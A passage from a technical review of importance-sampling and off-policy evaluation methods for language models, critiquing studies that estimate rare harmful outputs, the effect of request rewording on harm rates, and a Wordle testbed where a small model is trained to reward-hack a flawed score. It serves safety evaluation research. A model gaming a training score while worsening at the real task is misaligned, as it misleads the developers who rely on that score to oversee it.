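The limit has to hold for every response the target could write, including those missing from the log, so the largest observed weight can't be used in its place. In the numbered-plans example, most logs of 1,000 replies have a largest weight of 0.70, although a reply with a plan would have a weight of 3,000. Without a limit on the weights, a clean log gives no upper bound on the target's harm rate, because all of its harm could come from responses the sampling policy almost never writes.

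The way the target works sometimes limits the weights. Suppose the target is the logged model plus a filter that blocks 20% of responses and regenerates until one passes. Each passing response is then 1/0.8 times as likely as under the logged model, so no weight exceeds 1.25 and the bound is about 0.0004. Sampling from a mixture that includes the target also limits the weights. A limit on token ratios is rarely enough, because even a limit of 1.01 allows a sequence weight of 10 after about 230 tokens.

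A limit on the average squared weight gives a weaker bound, √(average squared weight × r). If the true ESS is 37% of n, the average squared weight is about 2.7, and observing no harm in 10,000 responses bounds the target's harm rate at about 2.9%. The evaluator needs the true ESS to use this bound and can't substitute the ESS computed from the log, because the log may be missing the largest weights.

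### Standard errors and intervals

The usual standard error of the unnormalised estimate is the standard deviation of the products w·f, divided by √n. For the self-normalised estimate, Owen's formula uses the normalised weights v, which sum to 1:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2\,(f_i-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

This formula includes harmless responses with large weights. In the example of ten responses, nine of them harmful, it gives a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 2 for the unnormalised estimate, although both estimates are 18%. Vehtari and colleagues recommend using the formula with smoothed weights when k-hat is below their warning level.

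A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. With heavy-tailed weights, the share of such intervals that contain the true value is often much lower than 95%, because the largest weights affect both the estimate and its standard error. When a sample lacks those weights, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow. The blog post *importance sampling with infinite variance* quotes a warning from Owen's notes that badly skewed weights can distort the variance estimate in a way that "masks the problem".

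Suppose a logged model writes insults in 2% of its responses and threats in 0.02%, while the target writes each of them 2% of the time. Insults have a weight of 1 and threats have a weight of 100. The target's harm rate is 4%. In a log of 1,000 responses:

- About 82% of the time there are no threats. The estimate is around 2%, with an interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, which excludes the true rate.
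- About 16% of the time there is one threat. The estimate is around 12%, with an interval of roughly −8% to 32%.
- In the remaining logs there are two or more threats, and the interval is wider still.

The estimate is unbiased, but its intervals contain the true harm rate only about 20% of the time. In the logs without threats, the average weight is around 0.98 when it should be 1, and ordinary variation in real weights would hide a gap that small.

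The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem. It draws new samples from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate each time and takes the interval from the spread of the results. If the log contains no threats, none of the new samples will either, so the interval is again about 1.1% to 2.9%. With one threat in the log, the interval is a more sensible 1% to 33% or so, because a bootstrap estimate of a harm rate can't be negative. The bootstrap's coverage is still about 20%.

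Jeunen and colleagues, who worked on recommendations at ShareChat, a social media company, measured interval coverage by simulation. Their logging policy drew five numbers from a normal distribution, and the target policies drew from shifted and mostly narrower ones. The rewards were small counts meant to resemble the number of days a user is active. They ran each simulation 2,000 times, with sample sizes from 8 to about a million. For the self-normalised estimate, the usual 95% intervals had poor coverage in samples of up to about 10,000.

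Their correction replaces the sample size n in the variance formula with a smaller number:

$$\tilde n=1+n\,\frac{\text{ESS}-1}{\text{ESS}}.$$

This multiplies the estimated variance by about ESS/(ESS − 1). The variance doubles when the ESS is 2, rises by about 1% when it is 100, and becomes infinite when a single response has all the weight. They tried the correction with four versions of the ESS. The sample size needed for the promised coverage fell by these factors on average:

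| ESS used in the correction | Reduction in sample size needed |
|---|---|
| Kish's formula | 6.4 times |
| Owen's ESS, using w\|f\| | 23 times |
| 1 / largest share of the weights | 37 times |
| 1 / largest share of w\|f\| | 61 times |

Both outcome-specific versions did better than their counterparts based on the weights alone. But the comparison covered only one family of simulated problems, with fairly common rewards, and the correction is a heuristic that has a large effect only when the ESS is low. In the log without threats, the 20 insults have equal weights, so the correction raises the variance by only about 5% and the interval still excludes the true rate.

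If the harmful responses all have about the same weight, the evaluator can instead use an exact interval for a proportion, for which Clopper–Pearson is the standard choice. In the log with five harmful responses, multiplying the interval's limits by the weight of 20 gives a harm rate between 0.32% and 2.3%, whereas the normal interval is 0.12% to 1.9%. For the proposal that is harmful half the time, the exact interval is 0.0091% to 0.0109%. These intervals have at least their nominal coverage if the unsampled harmful responses also have that weight. The threats did not meet this condition.

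### Estimates with a known answer

The best test of a rare-event estimate is to compare it with a reference value from a far larger plain sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) could obtain such values in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* because they used very small models and a harmless event. The models had one, two or four layers and always output their most likely next token. Wu and Hilton gave them random text and estimated how often they would output a particular token. For each model and each of eight kinds of random text, they obtained reference values from about 4.3 billion samples and chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

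Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. Importance sampling, which drew more of the inputs likely to produce the token, was usually the most accurate. It beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both approaches beat plain sampling. The scores don't fully reflect the accuracy of the raw estimates, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates to fit the reference values, which an evaluator without those values couldn't do.

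Wu and Hilton still wanted more work on extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the event, so it will probably return zero when such inputs are too hard to find. Parulekar and Liu later saw this happen with their rarest targets.

Other researchers have since studied rare outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst risk across many future queries, but found that repeated sampling required too much computation and instead used the probability of a fixed, hand-written harmful reply. Dorman and colleagues (2026) estimated rare outputs with a random walk through possible responses. Their experiments measured the readability of children's stories from a small model. Yang's group, which had independent references for its GPT-2 estimates, also studied outputs.

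### Angell and colleagues' test on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues ran the most direct test on harmful behaviour. They drew 10,000 plain samples from each of five safety-trained open-weight models for each of 313 harmful requests, more than 15 million responses in all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely response | Requests with any harm in 10,000 samples | Approximate number with a non-zero reference |
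|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 311 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 232 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 200 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 85 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 56 |

For the weighted estimates, they built a family of less safe variants of each model and used a tenth of the 313 requests to choose one variant as the proposal for all of them. They wanted the variant closest to the ideal proposal. They estimated closeness by importance sampling, so a kind of harm that none of the variants produced would not have affected the choice. They then drew up to 1,000 responses per request and used the unnormalised estimate. Most estimates agreed well with the references, which is the basis for the reported saving of 10 to 20 times. On every model, the chosen proposal had a lower error than any other they tried.

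They repeated the comparison for sycophancy and hallucination on two of the models, with 20 prompts for each trait. The prompts were innocent but leading, such as a question about an animal that doesn't exist. The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

This is good evidence for harms that occur more than about once in 1,000 responses, where a reference is based on ten or more harmful responses, but it is weaker for rarer harms. The 95% interval for a reference based on ten harmful responses runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. With only one harmful response, it runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end.

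Leaving out requests with a reference of zero biases the comparison. Suppose a request's true rate is one in 100,000 and its reference comes from 10,000 plain samples. About 90% of the time, the reference is zero and the comparison omits the request. Otherwise the reference is at least one in 10,000, so a perfect weighted estimate would look at least ten times too low. The omission can also hide overestimates. If a request has no harm in 10,000 plain samples, a weighted estimate of 0.1% is almost certainly too high, but the comparison would not include it. For Olmo-3-7B, the comparison left out about 82% of the requests.

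Angell and colleagues also raised every estimate below one in a million to that value before computing errors. When plain sampling finds no harm, its error therefore depends on this floor. A lower floor would make plain sampling look worse, so the measured advantage of the weighted estimate depends partly on where the floor is set. The floor also limits the measured error of a weighted estimate that is far too low.

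Some of the reported rates are much lower than the reference samples could verify. For one request to Phi-4, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², or one harmful response in 200 billion. Even if all 10,000 reference samples were harmless, they would show only that the rate was probably below 0.0003, a limit 60 million times higher. The estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the proposal produced kinds of harmful response that Phi-4 almost never produces and missed the kinds it does produce, as in the numbskull example.

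The estimate came from an experiment on wording, in which another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The most harmful rewording of the Phi-4 request had an estimated rate of 0.15%. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, rewording raised the estimate from exactly zero to 14%. Plain sampling confirmed that the high estimates were broadly right. In a subset of 100 requests, sampled 100 times each, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% for the original wordings to 61% for the worst rewordings on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% on Phi-4. This supports the conclusion that harm rates are very sensitive to wording. It does not support the tiny rates estimated for the original requests, because 100 plain samples at those rates would nearly always contain no harm.

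They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every held-out request was a paraphrase of one in the first group. The test therefore gives little indication of how well the method would predict the risk from new kinds of request.

Angell and colleagues don't report an effective sample size, Pareto k-hat, average weight or confidence interval for any weighted estimate. Kish's ESS and the average weight would have been of little use with such proposals, as the rare-harm example shows. For each request, the number of harmful responses, n_f and the largest response's share of the estimate would have been more useful. If the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² comes from 400 harmful responses with similar weights, it is at least precise for the kinds of harm that the proposal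 produced. If one response accounts for most of it, another run could easily give a rate a thousand times higher or lower. Their code is public, so other researchers could calculate these figures.

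## How the checks perform in off-policy evaluations of language models

The weight diagnostics should work better for a mean reward estimated from logged data than for the rare harms that Angell and colleagues measured. For two evaluations that used logged data, the true value is also known, so their diagnostics can be compared with the actual errors.

### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan had five policies answer the same 4,961 prompts. The log came from Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four policies were the targets:

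- The clone used the same model and prompt with a different random seed.
- The premium policy used a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
- The parallel-universe policy used the logging model, with a prompt telling it to imagine parallel universes and pick the reply that would most improve the user's life.
- The unhelpful policy used the logging model, with a prompt telling it to confuse and mislead the user.

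GPT-5 scored every response, and each policy's average score on its own responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, served as its true value. A much cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every response. Most of the estimators used GPT-5's scores for a fraction of the log, from 5% to 100%, to correct the cheaper judge's scores. Landesberg and Narayan tested 13 estimators with five such fractions, five sample sizes from 500 to about 5,000 and 50 random seeds, or 16,250 runs in all.

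| Estimator | Typical error | 95% intervals containing the truth | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Best policy identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses, uncorrected judge | 0.083 | 0% | 91% | 80% |
| Fresh responses, corrected judge | 0.026 | 86% | 94% | 90% |
| Log, raw weights, self-normalised | 0.160 | 98% | 38% | 9% |
| Log, stabilised weights | 0.025 | 99% | 47% | 19% |

Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly and identify the best of five policies 20% of the time. The error and interval columns leave out the unhelpful policy, but the ranking columns include it.

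With raw weights, the estimator ranked policies worse than guessing would, yet its intervals nearly always contained the true value because they were so wide. The standard error was about 0.18, so a typical interval was about 0.7 wide, while all the policies except the unhelpful one scored around 0.75. The uncorrected judge ranked policies well, but its scores were consistently biased and its narrow intervals always missed the true value. Interval coverage alone would therefore favour the less useful of these two methods. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting interval width, which shows that the raw-weight estimate can't separate the policies.

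In the last row, stabilised weights gave an error as small as that of fresh sampling, but their rankings were no better than chance.

### What an effective sample size of 95% measured

Landesberg and Narayan had expected stabilisation to make the log usable, because it raised the ESS so much:

| Target | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised weights | Hill estimate of k, raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
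| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.93 |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 1.8 |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 3.1 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 7.7 |

For the three changed policies, the ESS of the raw weights put the value of 4,961 logged responses at 20 to 35 fresh ones, and the estimates were indeed poor. The Hill estimates, which Landesberg and Narayan report as 1/k, also indicated that the raw weights were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan suggest requiring an ESS of at least 30% of n and a k of no more than 0.5. The raw weights of all four targets fail both requirements, while the stabilised weights pass both. They describe the result as importance weighting failing despite a high ESS, but only the stabilised weights had a high ESS.

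The stabilised weights are a different quantity. The procedure works as follows:

1. Fit two curves to the raw weights, one that can only rise with the cheap judge's score and one that can only fall. A third candidate gives every response a weight of 1.
2. Mix the candidates in whatever proportions minimise the variance of weight times reward.
3. If the variance of the mixed weights exceeds 1, shrink them towards 1 until it doesn't.
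4. Rescale the weights so that they average 1.

After this procedure, two responses with the same judge score get the same weight, even if the target is a million times more likely to write one than the other. The idea is sound if the reward depends on the response only through the judge's score, because the estimate then needs only the average weight at each score. But the curves are still fitted to the raw weights, which contain about as much information as 20 to 35 responses. Step 2 selects for low variance and never compares the result with the likelihoods. Step 3 guarantees an ESS of at least 50% for any target, however different from the logged model. An ESS of 95% therefore shows that the fitted curve is nearly flat, but it is not evidence that the two models are similar.

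A high ESS also limits what the estimate can be. For weights that average 1, the weighted average differs from the plain average of the log by the covariance between weights and rewards, so

$$\big|\hat\mu-\bar f\,\big|\;\le\;\text{CV}(w)\times\text{SD}(f)=\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{ESS}}-1}\;\times\;\text{SD}(f).$$

With an ESS of 95.4%, the estimate can differ from the log's average reward by at most 0.22 standard deviations, or about 0.04 if rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. The parallel-universe estimate therefore had to be close to the score of the policy that produced the log, however the target policy behaved.

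For the unhelpful policy, the stabilised weights could not have produced an accurate estimate. Landesberg and Narayan give this policy a corrected score of about 0.48, compared with around 0.75 for the others. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75 can't have a standard deviation above 0.43, so with an ESS of 84.6%, the estimate can't fall below about 0.56. An accurate estimate would have required a lower ESS.

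This probably explains the last row of the results table as well. The error column includes only targets whose true scores were close to the log's average, so an estimator that stays near that average has a small error on all of them. But it can't rank them, because its estimates for them are nearly the same.

### Testing the overlap explanation

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor overlap and support this by deriving a lower limit on the standard error. They define a region T of responses typical of the target. A response is in T if its average negative log-probability per token under the target is below the 90th percentile for the target's own responses, so 90% of the target's responses fall in T by construction. Their measure of overlap, β, is the share of logged responses that fall in T.

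If the two models differed only in how often they produce responses in T, each of those responses would have a weight of 0.9/β. A share β of the log would have this weight, so these responses would contribute β × (0.9/β)², or 0.81/β, to the average squared weight. Uneven weights within T increase this by a factor of 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two models within the region. Labels also contain noise, and a large weight magnifies it. If σ is the smallest standard deviation of that noise for any response in T, then

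$$\text{standard error}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{\beta}}\times\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

They recommend not relying on logged data when β is below 0.70, and they report how much the last two factors together inflate the standard error. Dividing the reported inflation by 0.9/√β shows how much of it comes from each factor:

| Target | β | Factor from overlap, 0.9/√β | Reported inflation | Factor left for uneven weights | √(n/ESS), raw weights |
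|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Parallel universe | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 | 47 | 13 |
| Premium | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 12 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 | 21 | 16 |

For the premium policy, the overlap share of 19% accounts for a factor of about 2 in an inflation of nearly 24. Uneven weights account for the remaining factor of 11.5, and the raw ESS had already implied a factor of about 12. The parallel-universe policy had the worst inflation of the three changed policies despite having the best overlap, so β explains little of the inflation.

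The overlap factor doesn't justify a limit of 70% either, because at that value it raises the standard error by only 8%. Landesberg and Narayan say they set the limit so that about 5,000 responses would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02 between policies. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, β is 19% and the weights within T are even, 4,961 responses are still enough to detect a difference of about 0.023. With the full inflation of 23.8 instead, the smallest detectable difference is 0.27. The benchmark also doesn't test the limit closely, since any value between 50% and 79% would have separated the clone from the other three.

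The reported inflation has a second problem. Its square should equal the part of the average squared weight that comes from responses in T, which can't exceed the average squared weight of the whole log. The inflation should therefore never exceed the last column of the table, but it does for all three changed policies, by a factor of more than four for the parallel-universe policy. This is most likely because the formula assumes the responses in T have 90% of the total weight, when the computed weights gave them much less. If Landesberg and Narayan estimated the unevenness from the weights within T, those weights made up less than half of the total for each changed policy. The clone's figures are consistent with 90%. An evaluator can compute this share directly, and a share far from 90% means that the weights are wrong or that the largest ones are missing from the sample.

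The bound also omits the variance that comes from different responses earning different rewards, which large weights increase. It depends on σ, the noise in labelling a fixed response. The weighted estimates used corrected scores from a judge running at a temperature of 0, which gives nearly the same score each time, so both σ and the bound are close to zero even when large weights raise the variance.

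The overlap share's one advantage over the ESS is that it can sometimes reveal that the log lacks typical target responses, because it is based on a comparison with the target's own responses and uses no importance weights. But it can also miss this gap. In the numbered-plans example, the logged replies are about as likely under the target as its own replies without plans. Nearly 90% of the log could therefore fall in T, well above the limit, even if the log contained no plans.

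### Separating likelihood errors from real differences

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate poor overlap from likelihood errors, which had cut the clone's ESS to 26%. They argue that likelihood errors can't be the whole problem, because if they were, stabilisation would have improved the rankings more. That argument is weak, because stabilisation fits a curve to the weights, and a curve fitted to wrong weights is also wrong.

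The clone allows a better estimate of how much scoring errors lowered the ESS. If these errors are independent of the real differences between models, the two effects on the ESS multiply. Suppose the errors were also as large for every target as for the clone. They would then have reduced the ESS by a factor of four. The ESS of the changed policies was 0.4% to 0.7% of n, or 140 to 250 times smaller than n, and without the errors it would have been about 1.5% to 2.7%. The rest of the loss would come from real differences between the models, so the estimates would still have been poor with perfect likelihoods.

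This calculation may understate the errors because the clone, like any identity test, can't reveal a mistake that affects both sets of scores equally. Scores from a different model could also have larger errors.

In an appendix simulation, Landesberg and Narayan eliminated likelihood errors by using exact weights. They drew sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. For the two larger differences between the target and logging policies, the overlap share fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400. The error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error of fresh sampling stayed near 0.01.

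Their own simulation contradicts their conclusion that no estimator can overcome this limit. The simulated reward depended only on the first token and random noise. An evaluator who knew this could have weighted each sequence by the first token's ratio alone, and the length would have made no difference. The log contained plenty of information about first tokens, and the other 399 ratios only added noise to the estimate. With real responses, an evaluator rarely knows that so much of the text is irrelevant to the reward.

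### Wordle, with exact probabilities

Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, avoided likelihood errors by using Wordle, a game in which a player has six guesses to find a hidden word. After each guess, green tiles mark correct letters in the right position and yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong position. The player was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. It could choose from only 156 words, so Roussel could compute the exact probability of every guess.

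The aim was to test whether logs can be used to detect reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score while getting worse at the real task. The training score was flawed because it gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. The real score rewarded solving the game in few turns. Roussel certified a policy as reward hacking if it had a higher training score and a lower real score than the common starting model.

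Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, so Roussel trained the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. One resulting hacker solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53% for the starting model, but it took so long that its real score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. Judged only by the share of games solved, it would have seemed to improve.

The log contained 2,000 games from a competent player that picked a random word 15% of the time, so every word had some chance of appearing. Roussel estimated each target's flawed score from this log, then let the target play to find the true value. Before seeing any results, Roussel decided to trust an estimate only if the ESS was at least 5% of n.

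| Target | ESS/n | Self-normalised estimate | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward as the logged player, slightly different settings | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 | about 0.01 |
| Trained on the flawed score, but not a hacker | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.014 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.000 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 0.122 |
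| Former hacker, certification withdrawn | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 0.059 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.017 |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.000 |

All three estimates that passed the ESS check were accurate to within about 0.015. The estimate for the worse player was correctly below the logged player's score of about 0.40, so a developer could have used it to reject that policy without running it.

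Of the five estimates that failed the ESS check, two matched the true value to three decimal places, one was slightly off and two were badly off. An ESS of 0.00 here means fewer than ten effective games out of 2,000. An estimate from so few games can be right by luck, particularly here, because self-normalised estimates must lie within the range of logged scores and the true values are all between 0.35 and 0.57. Low ESS correctly identified the estimates that were too unreliable to trust, but it didn't predict which of them would be wrong.

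The average weight, which should be 1, would have been a useful additional check. Roussel doesn't report it, but the sum of the weights can't exceed the ESS times the largest weight, so the results put an upper limit on the average. It was below 0.08 for the former hacker, whose largest weight was 15.3, and below 0.32 for the hacker that solved more games. The log lacked most of the weight that these two targets needed, and self-normalising hid the shortage. An unnormalised version of the estimate, which weights each turn's reward separately, gave 0.113 and 0.194 for these two policies, whose true values were 0.563 and 0.524.

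### Low ESS is not evidence of hacking

In Roussel's evaluations, the ESS was low for policies that had moved far from the logged player, whether or not they were hacking. All three certified hackers evaluated from the log had an ESS of 0.00, but the much better player also fell below the limit, at 0.03. The first benign policy had an ESS of 0.64, and the worse player, which Roussel had expected to fail, passed at 0.12.

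A fair test must compare a hacker with a benign policy equally far from the log. Roussel lowered the temperature of a benign policy until the variance of its weights was close to that of the hacker that solved more games. The benign policy still played well, better than the logged player. Roussel then split the log into 20 parts of 100 games and computed six diagnostics on each part: the ESS, the entropy of the weights, the share of the top 1% of weights, the largest weight, the variance and the estimated score.

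The first three diagnostics separated the two policies perfectly. But Roussel's stricter condition required a diagnostic to track the gap between flawed and real scores more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights. None of the six met this condition. The ESS came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44, below the required 0.50.

This negative result is tentative. With 20 parts, a correlation of 0.44 has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so a narrow miss is weak evidence. Roussel also notes that the estimate of the gap used the same unreliable weights as the diagnostics. The matching may also have been imperfect, because two sets of weights with equal variance have different effective sample sizes (ESS) if their averages differ, and the hacker's average was below 0.32. If the benign policy's average was near 1, the ESS could have separated the two only because the log lacked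 the hacker's largest weights.

Another measure did better on these policies. Roussel calculated the share of each target's own guesses that the logged player would choose only through random exploration. It was between 1% and 5% for the benign policies, 12% for the worse player and the former hacker, and 15% or 16% for the hackers. The much better player had a share of only 1% despite its low ESS. Most of its guesses were also plausible choices for the logged player, but it made them in different proportions, and the differences multiplied over several turns.

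Roussel calls this a candidate pattern, not a detector. The share would be low for a hacker that exploited the score with ordinary guesses and high for a good player with unusual tastes, but Roussel built neither player. The study used one small model, one logged player and a single random seed for the off-policy estimates. All the hackers exploited the same flawed score and learned from scripted players. One of them, the former hacker in the table, passed certification at first because its real score appeared to fall by 0.051. In two repeat runs the change was −0.002 and +0.002, and Roussel withdrew the certification.

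Wordle also has at most six decisions per game. The ESS still fell to almost nothing for half of the targets, even though the probabilities were exact and the log was designed to give every word a chance of being chosen. A chatbot's response involves hundreds of decisions, although two versions of a chatbot may differ less at each one.

### A sepsis policy with an effective sample of two patients

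A policy's true value is usually unknown, as it was for Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model to imitate how doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the model proposes eight treatments, each combining one of five fluid doses with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. A second model, trained on patient outcomes, picks one. Survival scores +1 and death −1, with a small discount for longer stays.

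They evaluated this policy on the records of 500 patients held out of training. Their main estimate combines fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts outcomes by regression, with a weighted correction. It gave a value of 0.881 for the policy and 0.667 for the doctors, a gain of 0.214 with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300.

Pei and colleagues limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios. The ESS was still only 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. A conventional neural network trained simply to imitate the doctors had an ESS of only 2.5, because small differences at each decision were enough to make the weights unusable over a hospital stay.

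The doctors' own policy had a perfect ESS of 500 because Pei and colleagues used the same model for both sides of the ratio. Nobody knows the probability with which a doctor chose a treatment, so they estimated it with that model. They note that the resulting weights equal 1 by construction and don't validate the model.

Because the ESS was low, they repeated the estimate without the limit on the ratios and got 0.877, almost the same value. They also reported the regression estimate by itself, which favoured the policy by 0.685 to 0.567. They treat agreement between the two methods as more informative than either one alone. But the main estimate already includes the regression, so the two aren't independent, as they acknowledge in an appendix.

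The regression alone accounts for 0.118 of the total gain of 0.214. The other 0.096, or 45%, comes from the weighted correction, which is based on the equivalent of about two patients. The regression also has to extrapolate wherever the policy chooses treatments that doctors seldom gave.

Some of the other estimates are visibly wrong. The true value of any policy must lie between −1 and 1, but a policy that chose treatments at random had an estimate of −1.498, with an interval from −1.996 to 0.838. One patient had 99% of the weight. Pei and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrap, and about 37% of bootstrap samples would leave that patient out. The estimate then depends on the next few patients and changes sharply, which widens the interval. The main policy's interval was much narrower despite a similar ESS. That can happen if the few heavily weighted patients all had outcomes close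 to what the regression predicted, even though the effective sample is still only about two patients.

At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the researchers enforced overlap before estimating anything. They blended each target policy with the doctors' estimated policy and chose the blend using separate validation patients. At every time step, the ESS had to be at least 10% of the number of validation patients, and no patient could have more than 10% of the weight. The estimated gain was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Because the interval includes zero, the data no longer showed a clear benefit where the diagnostics were acceptable. This doesn't refute the first result, because blending a target with the doctors' policy necessarily makes the two more alike, and the second analysis considered only five drug doses.

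Pei and colleagues list the low ESS among their limitations and call for a prospective study before any clinical use, but they still present the gain of 0.214 as their main finding. Their abstract gives the gain and its interval but not the ESS, whose value appears only in an appendix. They also cite an earlier sepsis evaluation by Lee and colleagues (2024), which had an ESS of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions, as evidence that the problem is common.

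### What the evaluations report

| Evaluation | ESS | Pareto k-hat | Average weight | Intervals for weighted estimates | Independent check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | no | no | no | no | 10,000 plain samples per request |
| Landesberg and Narayan | yes | no, but a Hill estimate | no | yes | scores of fresh responses |
| Roussel | yes | no | no | no | games played by the target |
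| Pei and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes | none |

The three evaluations that used logged data all report the ESS, but none of the four evaluations reports Pareto k-hat or the average weight. Roussel also gives the largest weight, which lets a reader work out that two of the Wordle averages were far below 1. Pei and colleagues give the largest weight only after rescaling the weights to average 1, so the same calculation isn't possible for their policy. Four evaluations are too few to establish what is normal in the field.

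Any reported ESS needs a label showing whether it was computed before or after the weights were stabilised. For the parallel-universe policy, the ESS is 0.6% before stabilisation and 95.4% after, with the same logged responses and the same target. Landesberg and Narayan report both figures, but their pseudocode for deciding whether to trust the log doesn't specify which weights to use, and it omits the 0.70 limit on overlap. If someone ran it on the stabilised weights, every policy in the benchmark would pass both the ESS and tail checks, including the one instructed to mislead its users.

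## What RLHF training systems monitor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that score well with a reward model, which developers fit to people's preferences. Automatic checkers can replace the reward model, and the experiments below all use maths or arithmetic problems. Training systems compute importance weights at every step and often log an effective sample size. An evaluator can rarely use that figure directly, because the software usually caps the weights or averages them over tokens before computing it.

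### Why training needs importance ratios

In each round of training, a model writes a batch of responses, a scorer rates them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better responses more likely. The standard formula for this adjustment assumes that the current model wrote the responses, which is seldom exactly true. Trainers often take several steps on the same batch, so the model has already changed by the second step. Generation and training may also run in parallel, in which case the responses come from a version several updates old. Even with identical weights, the generating and training programs can compute different probabilities for the same response. The model being trained is therefore the target policy, and the version that wrote the responses is the sampling policy.

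Developers train on old responses because waiting for new ones wastes GPU time. A few very long responses can hold up a whole batch. In one tool-use task, Huang and colleagues needed 420 GPU-hours when training waited for each batch and 169 when it did not, with similar final accuracy.

Trainers cap importance weights freely and accept the resulting bias, even though an evaluator would need an accurate estimate. One enormous weight can wreck the model in a single step, while a slightly biased update does little harm if later batches correct it. Trainers still can't ignore the bias. Li and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which bias from stale responses enters the next update, which moves the model further from the sampling policy and makes the next bias larger.

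### PPO clipping, clip fraction and KL

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for these updates. Write r for a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under a reference model, and A for the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(r\,A,\;\operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

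The clip function limits r to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Li gives 0.2 as a typical ε, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. A token in a good response stops affecting the update once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token in a bad response stops affecting it once its ratio falls below 0.8.

PPO's clipped objective doesn't always cap large ratios, unlike truncating importance weights. Suppose a token in a bad response has an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 50. With a clip range of 0.2, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −50. The objective takes the smaller term, −50, so the ratio counts in full.

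Many trainers log the clip fraction, which is the share of tokens on which the clip took effect. Some programs instead count every token with a ratio outside the range, which gives a higher figure. Either way, a ratio of 1.3 counts the same as a ratio of 300. The clip fraction also doesn't account for response length. If token log-ratios are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, only about one token in 8,000 has a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2, but the sequence weights for 2,000-token responses have an ESS of 0.67% of n.

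The clip fraction also depends on the reference model. Many implementations compare the current model with a snapshot from the start of the update, not with the model that generated the responses. On the first step, every ratio is then 1 and the clip fraction is zero, however old the responses are. Li calls it a common mistake to treat the two models as the same. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) ran an asynchronous experiment in which responses could be ten versions old. Their baseline, GRPO, is a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. It took one step per batch, so its clip never took effect. A separate cap limited the correction for stale responses.

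The other common reading is an approximate KL divergence. With r now measured against the sampling policy, there are two usual estimates, both averaged over the sampled tokens:

$$\text{direct}=\overline{-\log r},\qquad\qquad \text{k3}=\overline{\,r-\log r-1\,}.$$

The direct estimate of the KL divergence can be negative in a particular batch. The k3 estimate has the same expected value but is never negative, and it varies less when the divergence is small.

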